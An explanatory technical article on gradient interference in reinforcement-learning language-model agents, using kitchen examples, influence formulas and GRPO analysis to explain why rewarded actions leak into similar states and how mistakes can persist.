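# Gradient interference between similar states in reinforcement learning agents

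## The problem and the background needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and then making successful actions more likely. Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network. When training adjusts the network for one situation, it also changes what the agent does in other situations that the network represents in a similar way. This helps if those situations call for the same action. If they call for a different one, the agent becomes more likely to get them wrong, a problem called gradient interference.

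Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has learned to pick up an apple and heat it in the microwave. When it is next instructed to cool an apple, it picks up the apple and carries it to the microwave.

The agent may have misread the instruction, but its training may also be to blame. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that when an agent's states look alike, an update that reinforces a good action in one state can also strengthen a wrong action in another. Here, rewarding the walk to the microwave during the heating task would also have strengthened that walk in similar states, such as standing in a kitchen holding an apple with an instruction to cool it, which may differ from the heating instruction by a single word.

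### How a reward becomes a change in behaviour

The *state* is what the agent has in view when it acts. Here, that is the instruction, what the agent has done so far and what the kitchen looks like now. An *action* is one move, such as going to the fridge. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the first state to the last. The *reward* is the number the environment returns for an episode, often a single 1 or 0 at the end.

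Raw rewards are a poor training signal. If an agent already succeeds nine times in ten, one more success is weak evidence that its latest choices were good. Most methods therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average.

Policy-gradient methods convert advantages into changes to the policy. For each action the agent took, the method works out which small change to the network's parameters would raise the logarithm of that action's probability fastest. This direction is the gradient. The method then moves the parameters along it in proportion to the advantage, forwards if the advantage is positive and backwards if it is negative. For a single action *a* in state *s*:

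$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is all the parameters together, α is the learning rate (a small number that sets the size of the step), A is the advantage, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the action. In practice, the method averages over many actions before each update. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the episode's total reward in place of A in the basic rule. That version is noisy enough to make training unstable, so they use GRPO, the group-based method explained below.

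The formula mentions no state other than *s*. Any side effect on another state has to come through θ.

### Separate entries and shared parameters

Suppose the policy were a table with a separate row of adjustable numbers for each state. An update for "heat the apple" would change only the numbers in that row, so training on one state could not interfere with another. The policy also could not generalise, because a row that was never updated would keep its initial values, however much its state resembled one the agent had learned to handle.

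A network computes the action probabilities for every state from the same parameters, rather than storing a separate row for each state. A policy with only three weights can show the effect of this sharing. Suppose an agent is holding some food and chooses between the microwave and the fridge. One weight applies whenever the agent is holding food, one is for the word "heat" and one is for the word "cool". The log-odds of choosing the microwave are the sum of the weights that apply. All three weights start at zero, so the probability of choosing the microwave starts at 50 per cent in every state.

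The agent now heats an apple successfully. If the product of the advantage and the learning rate is 1, the policy gradient adds 0.5 to both the "food" and "heat" weights, which raises the probability of choosing the microwave in that state to 73 per cent. If the next task is to heat a potato, the same two weights apply, so the agent chooses the microwave 73 per cent of the time even though it has never handled a potato. If the next task is to cool an apple, only the "food" weight applies, but it still raises the probability of choosing the microwave from 50 to 62 per cent. The same update therefore produces positive transfer to the potato task and interference with the cooling task.

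Training can correct this only if the agent practises cooling. If it tries the microwave when asked to cool food and fails, it receives an equally large negative advantage, which lowers both the "food" and "cool" weights. The probability of choosing the microwave falls to 44 per cent in the cooling state, but it also falls from 73 to 65 per cent in the heating state, where the microwave was the right choice. With enough practice at both tasks, the agent's choice comes to depend on the words "heat" and "cool" and no longer on the food it is holding.

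Liu and colleagues call the influence of one sample's update on similar samples *gradient coupling*, whether it helps or harms learning. Coupling speeds up learning when two similar samples both show good actions or both show bad ones, but it causes problems when one action is good and the other is bad. Removing coupling entirely would also remove its benefits, because the agent would have to learn each state separately, as a tabular agent does. The strength of the coupling between any two states depends on their gradients, and working it out for a real network requires a separate derivation.

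### When the state is text

A language model becomes an agent when its output goes to an environment and the environment's response comes back as input. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. At each step, the agent observes a state and writes an action, which is a string of tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads and writes). The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each token in turn. The log-probability of the whole action is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

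Different actions can share most of their text. "Go to fridge 1" and "go to microwave 1" differ in one word, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of some tokens in the other. The action also usually contains more than the command. The agents that Liu and colleagues train write some reasoning and then the command, and the update covers both.

The states are also similar by construction. In Liu and colleagues' household prompt, fixed wording surrounds a few slots: the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and the list of commands valid at that step. From one step to the next, the task and the wording stay the same, and essentially only one observation is new. Xi and colleagues define the state as the full history of actions and observations, so each state contains the whole previous one.

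Two states can look the same even when the agent is at different points in its task. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that visits the same countertop twice, empty-handed both times, but has found and moved the object it was after between the visits. A summary that records only the agent's location and what it is holding gives both visits the same label, although the sensible next action may well differ. The paper's agents see only the two most recent steps of history, a common way to limit the length of the input when episodes are long. Feng and colleagues note that an episode in one environment can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens.

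### Scoring attempts against each other

Older methods estimate the advantage with a second network that predicts how well the agent will do from each state. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does without one. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

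$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i* and *G* is the number of attempts.

If an agent tries to heat an apple four times and only the first attempt succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If two attempts had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

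The exact values depend on how the code computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes about GRPO in general. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root changes 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation is also open to question, because it inflates the scores in lopsided groups. A lone success among eight attempts gets 2.65, and Feng and colleagues warn that very easy and very hard tasks can end up with outsized gradients. They also try a version that only subtracts the mean.

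Plain GRPO gives one advantage to the entire episode. Every action in the successful attempt above gets 1.73, including any needless look in a drawer. Many researchers blame this for the bad habits that agents pick up in training. Liu and colleagues disagree because useless actions also appear in failed attempts, often more frequently, so on average they should become less likely. If they are right, something other than the scoring must make these actions persist, and they suggest it is interference.

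Gradients from many actions can interfere in a single update because they all act on the same parameters. The 2026 countertop study used 16 tasks per update, with eight attempts at each and up to 50 steps per household episode, so one update could combine the gradients of as many as 6,400 actions.

### Three environments and three levels of test

Most of the evidence on language-model agents comes from small text worlds, where a program can check success. The models are also small, typically 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

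*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text version of a simulated home in which the agent types commands such as "open", "take" or "heat" to find objects and put them where the instruction says. The six types of task include heating an object and cooling one. The usual reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as wiring a metal fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity. The agent earns a score between 0 and 1 that rises as it completes the stages of the experiment.

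*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent searches, clicks through pages and buys a product to match a written request. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at purchase, depending on how well the product fits the requested type, features, options and price.

Several papers report ALFWorld and ScienceWorld results at three levels, following *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the ALFWorld version. L0 tests the agent on seen tasks, where the rooms and assignments are familiar but the objects may be in new places or different numbers. L1 tests familiar types of task in unseen cases, which in ALFWorld means rooms that the agent never entered in training. L2 tests types of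 task that were left out of training.

In ALFWorld, L2 holds out two task types, cooling an object and placing two objects, while heating stays in the training set. The apple example is therefore close to what L2 tests, because agents practise with the microwave and then face instructions that call for the fridge. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses the same division. In ScienceWorld, Liu and colleagues hold out the last task type in each topic.

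Agents do much worse at L2 than at L1, but the drop has more than one possible cause. In Cheng and colleagues' set-up, the L1 agent trains on all six task types and the L2 agent on four. Leaving out the other two removes 1,346 of the 3,553 training tasks, by Shridhar and colleagues' count, so the L2 agent had less varied training as well as a harder test.

An agent might also fail to cool an apple because nothing in its training showed it how. In the three-weight policy, it would then choose between the two appliances with equal probability. If interference is the cause, the agent should prefer the microwave, and that preference should have been weaker or absent before it trained on heating. Testing this requires the probabilities of particular actions before and after an update, which a success rate at the end of training does not provide.

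## How one update changes action probabilities in another state

A short calculation predicts how much an update for one state will raise or lower an action's probability in another. It uses only the gradients of the action log-probabilities in the two states, and it works for any network trained with policy gradients, provided the step is small.

### The influence formula

Suppose the agent trains on action *a* in state *s*, and let *a′* be an action in some other state *s′* that the update did not use. Each parameter moves a little, and log π(*a′* | *s′*) responds in proportion to its sensitivity to that parameter. The gradient of log π(*a′* | *s′*) is the list of those sensitivities. Multiplying each parameter's movement by the matching sensitivity and adding up the products gives the first-order Taylor approximation:

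$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(a' \mid s') \approx \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s') + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta)$$

The policy-gradient rule fixes the movement: θ<sub>new</sub> − θ equals α *A* ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*). Substituting it gives the influence formula:

$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \approx \alpha \, A \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s') \big\rangle$$

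The angle brackets stand for the dot product, so the last factor is the gradient inner product. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that solve mathematics problems, treating a whole written solution as the action. The formula's error is on the order of the learning rate squared, so halving the learning rate halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter.

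The formula contains the advantage of *a* but not that of *a′*, because the agent need not have tried *a′* or ever visited *s′*.

If *a′* and *s′* are the same as *a* and *s*, the inner product is the squared length of one gradient, which cannot be negative. Rewarding an action therefore makes it more likely in its own state. The inner product is also symmetric. If rewarding the microwave in a heating task raises its log-probability in a cooling task by some amount, an equally large penalty for the microwave in the cooling task would have lowered its log-probability in the heating task by the same amount. The three-weight policy behaved this way when a failure at cooling made the agent worse at heating.

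A real update combines many actions, and to first order their influences simply add up. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, write the sum for a group of attempts at one task. If attempt *j* has advantage *A<sub>j</sub>* and gradient *g<sub>j</sub>*, and *g′* is the gradient of log π(*a′* | *s′*), then the change is

$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \approx \alpha \sum_j A_j \langle g_j, g' \rangle$$

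Similarity causes a leak only when attempts differ in their inner products with *g′*. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if every attempt had the same inner product, the influences would cancel exactly, however large that inner product was. The update leaks into the cooling task because attempts that used the microwave have both positive advantages and a larger inner product with "microwave, when cooling" than attempts that went to a drawer.

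For a model with billions of parameters, each gradient has billions of components, so calculating inner products for many pairs takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues rely on using the formula in reverse, which means taking the step, measuring how much log π(*a′* | *s′*) changed, and inferring the inner product from that change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) do much the same in ALFWorld in *Gradient Coupling*, a later version of their paper on reward miscalibration. They take one gradient step on one prompt and output, and find that the probability of a similar pair shifts noticeably.

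### When the side effect helps and when it harms

The advantage and the gradient inner product can each be positive or negative. The update makes *a′* more likely in *s′* when the two have the same sign and less likely when their signs differ. Whether that change is good depends on whether *a′* is the right action in *s′*, which the formula does not include.

| Advantage of *a* | Inner product | Probability of *a′* | Where this helps | Where this harms |
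|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Rises | Success with the microwave when heating an apple makes the microwave likelier for heating a potato | The same success makes the microwave likelier for cooling an apple |
| Positive | Negative | Falls | Success with the microwave when heating an apple makes the fridge less likely for heating a potato | The same success makes the fridge less likely for cooling an apple |
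| Negative | Positive | Falls | Failure with the microwave when cooling an apple makes the microwave less likely for cooling a potato | The same failure makes the microwave less likely for heating an apple |
| Negative | Negative | Rises | Failure with the microwave when cooling an apple makes the fridge likelier for cooling a potato | The same failure makes the fridge likelier for heating an apple |

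A positive inner product therefore doesn't guarantee a helpful effect. The gradient of a log-probability always points towards making the action more likely, even if the action was a mistake. Some of the literature seems to suggest otherwise. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020), for example, calls interference constructive when the inner product is positive and destructive when it is negative. But it uses the gradients of two objectives, and an objective's gradient already reflects whether the network should raise or lower its output.

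Multiplying by both advantages reconciles the two conventions. Let *A′* be the advantage that *a′* would have earned in *s′*. The update helps if

$$A \, A' \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s') \big\rangle$$

is positive and harms if it is negative. For the microwave in a heating task and the microwave in a cooling task, *A* is positive, *A′* is negative and the inner product is positive, so the product is negative. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks that predict future reward: if two nearby states have errors of opposite sign, correcting one makes the other worse.

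### Why the same action leaks

The inner product is easier to interpret in the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn the state into a representation, a vector *h*. The last layer has a weight matrix *W* with one row for each action. Multiplying *W* by *h* gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

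If *p* is the vector of action probabilities in state *s*, and *e<sub>a</sub>* is the vector with a 1 in the position of action *a* and zeros elsewhere, then the gradient of log π(*a* | *s*) with respect to *W* is (*e<sub>a</sub>* − *p*)*h*<sup>⊤</sup>. When the advantage is positive, the update adds a multiple of *h* proportional to 1 − *p<sub>a</sub>* to the row for *a*, and subtracts a multiple proportional to *p<sub>b</sub>* from the row for every other action *b*.

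The inner product of two such matrices splits into two factors:

$$\big\langle \nabla_W \log \pi(a \mid s), \; \nabla_W \log \pi(a' \mid s') \big\rangle = \langle e_a - p, \; e_{a'} - p' \rangle \; \langle h, h' \rangle$$

where *p′* and *h′* are the probabilities and the representation in *s′*.

The factor ⟨*h*, *h′*⟩ measures how similarly the network represents the two states. It is large when the vectors are long and point in nearly the same direction, and zero when they are at right angles. A table with a separate entry for each state is equivalent to giving each state a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the factor is zero for any two different states. A network cannot keep every pair of vectors at right angles if *h* has fewer dimensions than there are states.

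The factor ⟨*e<sub>a</sub>* − *p*, *e<sub>a′</sub>* − *p′*⟩ depends on the actions. If *a′* is the same action as *a*, it works out as

$$(1 - p_a)(1 - p'_a) + \sum_{b \neq a} p_b \, p'_b$$

No part of this expression can be negative, so if we consider only the last layer, rewarding an action in one state never makes it less likely in another state whose representation points in a similar direction. This is why an agent that learns to heat food in the microwave becomes more likely to choose the microwave when it has to cool food, rather than make a random mistake.

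For two different actions, the factor is −*p<sub>a′</sub>* − *p′<sub>a</sub>* + ⟨*p*, *p′*⟩, which is usually negative and often small. With ten equally likely actions in both states, the factor is 0.9 for the same action and −0.1 for any other. The update therefore raises the rewarded action's probability a lot in the similar state and slightly lowers the probability of each of the other nine.

In some cases, rewarding one action also makes an unrewarded action more likely in a similar state. Suppose both states offer three actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Rewarding the first action takes probability away from the third, and some of that probability goes to the second. The factor is 1.715 for the first action and 0.715 for the second, so both become more likely in the similar state, though the rewarded action gains more.

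*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes the same pieces under other names. It splits one example's influence on another into a prediction gap, a similarity and a normalisation. In the last layer, the prediction gap is *e<sub>a</sub>* − *p*, the similarity is ⟨*h*, *h′*⟩, and the normalisation converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Ren compares the prediction gap to a force. An action that already has a probability of 0.99 has almost no gap left, so rewarding it again exerts little force on any state, including the one where it was taken.

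### The microwave and the fridge

Suppose an agent holding an apple has only two actions, microwave and fridge, and chooses either with probability 0.5 whatever the instruction. Its representation has two numbers. The first is 1 in both states, because the scene is the same. The second is small and depends on the instruction:

- "heat": *h*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0.2)
- "cool": *h*<sub>2</sub> = (1, −0.2)

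Updates change only the last layer, and the learning rate is 1. We track the logit gap, which is the microwave's score minus the fridge's score. When the gap is zero, each action has a probability of 0.5.

The agent heats the apple successfully and receives an advantage of +1. Since *e<sub>a</sub>* − *p* is (0.5, −0.5), the microwave's row of weights gains half of *h*<sub>1</sub> and the fridge's row loses half of it. The gap between their logits in any state with representation *h′* therefore grows by ⟨*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h′*⟩. In the heating state, the gap grows by 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, which raises the probability of the microwave to 0.739. In the cooling state, where the microwave is the wrong choice, the gap grows by almost as much, 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, which raises the probability of the microwave to 0.723.

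If the representation of "cool" were (1, −5) instead, the inner product would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the probability of choosing the microwave in the cooling state would stay at 0.5. The two states would still have the same first number, but the product of their second numbers would cancel the product of their first.

Suppose the agent uses the original representations again but trains on both states at once, with rewards for choosing the microwave to heat and the fridge to cool. The success with the microwave widens the gap in the heating state by 1.04, and the success with the fridge narrows it by 0.96. The net gain is 0.08, so learning is 13 times slower than when the agent trained on heating alone. The agent still learns in the right direction, as the probability of choosing the microwave rises to 0.52 for heating and falls to 0.48 for cooling. This happens because the two updates cancel in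 the first number of the representation but add up in the second, which distinguishes the instructions.

| Training | Probability of microwave when heating | Probability of microwave when cooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One update on heating | 0.739 | 0.723 |
| Ten updates on heating | 0.956 | 0.944 |
| One update on both | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Eighteen updates on both | 0.742 | 0.258 |

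After eighteen joint updates, the agent is about as good at heating as it was after a single update on heating alone, but it can now also cool. In this example, when the agent trains on both states, interference slows learning but causes no lasting error.

If a batch contained six heating successes for every five cooling successes, the first update would make the agent less likely to choose the fridge in the cooling state, because 6 × 0.96 is more than 5 × 1.04. With small enough steps, further training would correct this. As heating becomes reliable, its prediction gap shrinks, while the growing error at cooling makes each success with the fridge produce a larger update. But the agent has to keep trying the fridge for this to happen, and it becomes less likely to do so as the error grows.

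If the agent never trains on cooling, nothing corrects the error that heating updates cause in the cooling state. After ten updates on heating, the agent chooses the microwave 94 per cent of the time when it should be cooling the apple. By then the updates are small because the agent has little left to learn about heating, but the error remains. This situation arises in ALFWorld's L2 test, where the agent's training excludes cooling.

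A language model has been trained on plenty of text about fridges, so it would start out favouring the fridge for cooling. Suppose it initially chose the microwave 20 per cent of the time when cooling and 50 per cent of the time when heating. The first heating update would raise its probability of choosing the microwave when cooling to about 40 per cent, and ten updates would raise it to 81 per cent. The model would have been better at cooling before these updates, which distinguishes interference from lack of practice.

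These numbers follow from the representations chosen for the example, which are very similar, with a cosine of 0.92. In the three-weight policy, the two states had a cosine of 0.5, and about half of the change in log-odds carried over from one to the other. The similarity between gradients in real agents has to be measured, which the section on language-model agents discusses.

### The rest of the network

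In a real agent the layers below *W* learn too. Li and colleagues work out the full inner product for a language model. For one token in each of two outputs, their result reads

$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \langle q, q' \rangle \, \langle h, h' \rangle + \big\langle J^\top W^\top q, \; J'^\top W^\top q' \big\rangle$$

with *q* short for *e* − *p*, the prediction gap at that token. The first term is the product of factors from the last layer. The second comes from the rest of the network, often called the backbone. *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*q* is the direction in which *h* would have to move to raise the token's log-probability fastest, and *J* is a matrix that records how *h* responds to each backbone parameter. For whole outputs, both terms become sums over every pair of tokens.

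The backbone term can have either sign, and ⟨*h*, *h′*⟩ does not determine it. When two prompts differ by one word and the token is the same, *J* and *J′* are probably close, and the backbone probably adds to the leak. Two states whose last-layer representations are orthogonal can still influence each other through earlier layers. In the kitchen example, the representation (1, −5) stopped the leak only because the backbone was frozen.

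Analyses of the output layer alone leave this term out. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) assume that the network is expressive enough to produce any representation, so they can study *W* and the representations without tracking the backbone's parameters. They use this analysis to explain how penalties on wrong answers can hold down the probability of right ones, a problem discussed in a later section. Liu and colleagues use their expression, a sum of ⟨*h*, *h′*⟩ terms weighted by the similarity of the prediction gaps, as the gradient coupling in GRPO, and conclude from it that training should push the representations of good and bad actions apart.

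That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. Separating the representations certainly reduces the last-layer term, but its effect on the backbone term is unknown and cannot be derived algebraically. Li and colleagues, who include the backbone term, write that similar hidden states directly amplify interference. This is strictly true only of the last-layer term, and only where ⟨*q*, *q′*⟩ is positive. Their formula does not bound the backbone term, so the claim needs measurements to support it.

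Agents' outputs share a lot of boilerplate, such as the "go to" in "go to fridge 1", but under the token-level formula it adds little to the last layer's inner product. If the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.99 in both states, the factor ⟨*q*, *q′*⟩ is at most 0.0002. If the model is split evenly between "microwave" and "fridge" in both states and the same word is chosen in each, the factor is 0.5, at least 2,500 times as large. Most of the last-layer influence therefore comes from the words where the model was undecided, including those in the reasoning that precedes the command.

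### Where the approximation breaks down

The influence formula is accurate only for small steps, and the step in the kitchen example is too large. The probabilities in the table are still correct, because the logits in that example change in exact proportion to the weights. But the formula for log-probabilities predicts that the first update will raise the log-probability of the microwave in the heating state by 0.52, which would put its probability at 0.84 rather than 0.739. It overshoots because the softmax curve flattens as the probability rises. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted and true changes in log-probability agree to within 0.3 per cent.

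Liu et al. and Nguyen et al. both train with a learning rate of one millionth. Even at this rate, an update can change the output a lot, because it adjusts all the parameters at once and the many small adjustments can add up.

The choice of optimiser matters more. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language-model training generally uses Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first update, Adam therefore moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. In the kitchen, this increases the influence of the small number that distinguishes "heat" from "cool". Training on heating alone would then widen the gap in the cooling state only 67 per cent as much as in the heating state, compared with 92 per cent under plain gradient descent. Training on both at once would be 6 times slower than training on heating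 alone, rather than 13 times.

Adam can also increase the effect on other states. With "cool" represented as (1, −5), plain gradient descent left the action probabilities in the cooling state unchanged, but Adam's first step would shift them strongly towards the fridge. The fridge happens to be the right choice here, though the same shift would be a serious error if both states called for the microwave. Under Adam, an update for one state can therefore change the action probabilities in another even when their gradients are at right angles.

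Adam also uses momentum, so each step includes a running average of earlier gradients. Bengio and colleagues derive how this changes the influence of a single update. At a common setting, where the running average keeps nine tenths of its old value, only a tenth of the effect on another state comes from the current gradient, and the rest comes from earlier ones. In their Atari agents, updates could slightly worsen predictions for neighbouring states under plain gradient descent or RMSProp, which rescales steps as Adam does. The results differed with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum, and they suspect that momentum reduces the harm.

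GRPO clips the update when an action's probability has moved too far from its value under the policy that generated the attempts, and it often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Deng and colleagues leave both out of their analysis. They argue that GRPO trains on fresh attempts, so the current policy is nearly identical to the one that generated them and clipping rarely takes effect. This argument is sound for the first step on a batch but weaker for later steps.

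The largest uncertainty is how the inner products change during training. Every update to the backbone moves *h* and *h′*, so a value from the start of training may be wrong by the end. Bengio and colleagues show that the rate of change depends on the curvature of the objectives. Assuming that networks respond fairly smoothly to their inputs, they argue that training should pull apart similar examples with conflicting targets. If so, practising both heating and cooling would gradually reduce the interference between them, but this effect would be absent in an agent that practises only heating.

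Evidence is mixed on whether the similarity term stays stable during training. Ren finds it relatively stable while a network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and Bengio and colleagues likewise report that the inner products of their networks' output gradients stay fairly steady. Language models under reinforcement learning seem to behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues observe that each update increasingly changes outputs on other problems as training goes on. A single-step formula can explain how an update harmfully changes action probabilities in another state, but whether such changes accumulate over hundreds of updates depends on what the agent practises and how its representations change.

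## When the leaked push outweighs the penalty on a bad action

In the kitchen example, the agent never practised cooling, so nothing corrected the error that the heating updates caused. On tasks the agent does practise, a bad action causes failures, which should make the action less likely. Yet agents that have trained on ALFWorld for many updates still return to places they have already searched. Liu and colleagues accept that training penalises such actions, but argue that updates from similar states can push the actions' probability up, sometimes by more than the penalty lowers it.

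### How strong the penalty is

Suppose every attempt at a task includes one decision where the agent might make a mistake, which it does with probability *q*. The mistake raises the attempt's probability of failure from *p* to *p* + *r*.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward over all attempts is 1 − *p* − *qr*. Attempts that contain the mistake average 1 − *p* − *r*. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage is the reward minus the overall average, so the mistake's expected advantage is

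$$(1 - p - r) - (1 - p - qr) = -r(1-q)$$

The mistake appears in a fraction *q* of attempts. Weighting by that frequency gives Lemma 3.1 of Liu and colleagues:

$$\text{frequency-weighted expected advantage} = -r\,q\,(1-q)$$

Take *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5. Of the attempts that contain the mistake, 30 per cent succeed anyway and get an advantage of +0.5, while 70 per cent fail and get −0.5. The failures outweigh the successes, so the average advantage is −0.2, or −0.1 after weighting.

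The weighted figure is also the one that matters for learning. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the mistake, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is −*rq*(1−*q*), which is therefore the expected policy gradient.

The penalty is strongest at *q* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1, because GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group. If the agent makes the mistake 95 per cent of the time, there is a 66 per cent chance that all eight attempts in a group contain it, leaving no attempt without the mistake for comparison. At 5 per cent, there is the same chance that none of the attempts contain it.

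The lemma assumes that every attempt reaches the decision, that the added risk is always the same, and that the group's average reward equals the policy's true average. In a group of eight, each attempt's own reward is part of the average, which shrinks the penalty by an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation also rescales the penalty (doubling it in the example above), but neither effect changes the sign.

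### Adding a push from other states

Now suppose that updates from similar states, where the same action is right, raise the log-odds of the mistake by a constant amount *c*, measured in the same units as the penalty. The log-odds then change in proportion to

$$c - r\,q\,(1-q)$$

The two forces balance when

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4c/r}\right)$$

With *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.05, the solutions are about 0.15 and 0.85. Below 0.15, the push is stronger than the penalty, so the mistake becomes more common. Between 0.15 and 0.85, the penalty is stronger, so the probability of the mistake falls back to 0.15, which is therefore a stable point. Above 0.85, the push is stronger again and the probability rises towards 1, so 0.85 is a tipping point.

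| Push *c*, with *r* = 0.4 | Mistake settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.09 | 34% | 66% |
| Above 0.10 | Does not settle | Rises from any starting point |

At the resting point of 15 per cent, the mistake lowers the success rate by about 6 percentage points. An agent past the tipping point eventually loses the full 40 points. The penalty cannot exceed *r*/4, which is 0.1 here, so a larger constant push always outweighs it.

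Liu and colleagues call the range below *q* = 0.5 the "safe regime", because there the penalty grows as the mistake becomes more common. They call the range above it the "danger zone", because there the penalty weakens and the mistake can keep growing. The penalty peaks at 0.5, but whether the mistake grows also depends on the size of the push. With a push of 0.05, a mistake at 60 per cent falls back to 15 per cent, even though it starts in the danger zone. A mistake at 10 per cent starts in the safe regime but rises towards 100 per cent if the push is 0.12. Even in the safe regime with a small push, the mistake never disappears completely.

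### Why the push fades

Treating the push as a constant *c* makes interference look more permanent than it should be. The push comes from rewarding the same action in states where it is right, and those updates shrink as the agent masters those states. If the right action has probability *g* there and competes with a single alternative, the push is proportional to *g*(1−*g*). As *g* rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the push becomes about 25 times weaker. A push that began at 0.05 would end at 0.002, which moves the tipping point from 85 to 99.5 per cent. The penalty would then outweigh the push again for many mistakes that had passed the earlier tipping point.

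They would come back slowly, though, and a training run can easily end before the correction is complete. Even without the leaked push, a mistake made 99 per cent of the time takes about twelve times as long to fall to 50 per cent as one made 85 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, all eight attempts contain the mistake in 92 per cent of groups.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a small model with the same behaviour. Two contexts share parameters and call for different actions, and the agent trains on both with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The agent learns the right action in each context when the two are equally frequent. When one is more frequent, the agent first comes to prefer that context's action in both, a phase the paper calls "transient collapse".

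The push lasts indefinitely only if the network cannot distinguish the two states. No parameter setting is then right for both, so the network can only reach a compromise. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) gives an example in which one parameter sets an action's probability in two states, but the action's advantage is positive in one and negative in the other. Plain policy gradient still converges to the best compromise, while a modified gradient that helps policies escape near-certain bad choices in the tabular case gets stuck at a worse one.

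Some states in ALFWorld are indistinguishable when the prompt contains only the last few steps, as with the two visits to the same countertop. When states differ by a word such as "heat" or "cool", the input contains the information the network needs to tell them apart, so the leaked push should be temporary.

### Starting on the right side of the tipping point

Many researchers fine-tune an agent on examples of successful behaviour before reinforcement learning starts, a stage known as a cold start. The tipping point may be one reason this helps. With a push of 0.05, an agent that starts out making the mistake 90 per cent of the time gets worse, while one that starts at 60 per cent gets better under the same rewards. Supervised training can lower the mistake's initial probability below the tipping point. The prompt suggestions that Liu and colleagues add to their remedy have the same purpose.

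The cold start makes five passes over 1,000 samples from successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model's success rates after GRPO training, with and without the cold start.

| | Seen tasks (L0) | New cases of familiar types (L1) | New task types (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, no cold start | 82.7% | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| ALFWorld, cold start | 88.3% | 87.2% | 50.4% |
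| ScienceWorld, no cold start | 33.2% | 30.5% | 14.2% |
| ScienceWorld, cold start | 53.1% | 51.3% | 28.4% |

These gains fit the tipping-point account but are weak evidence for it, because the demonstrations also teach the agent how to do the tasks and give GRPO more to learn from. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 task groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Such groups provide no information about which actions help with the task, so a bad action in them goes unpenalized even if nothing leaks from other states. A better test would compare two agents with equal initial success rates but different initial probabilities of a particular mistake.

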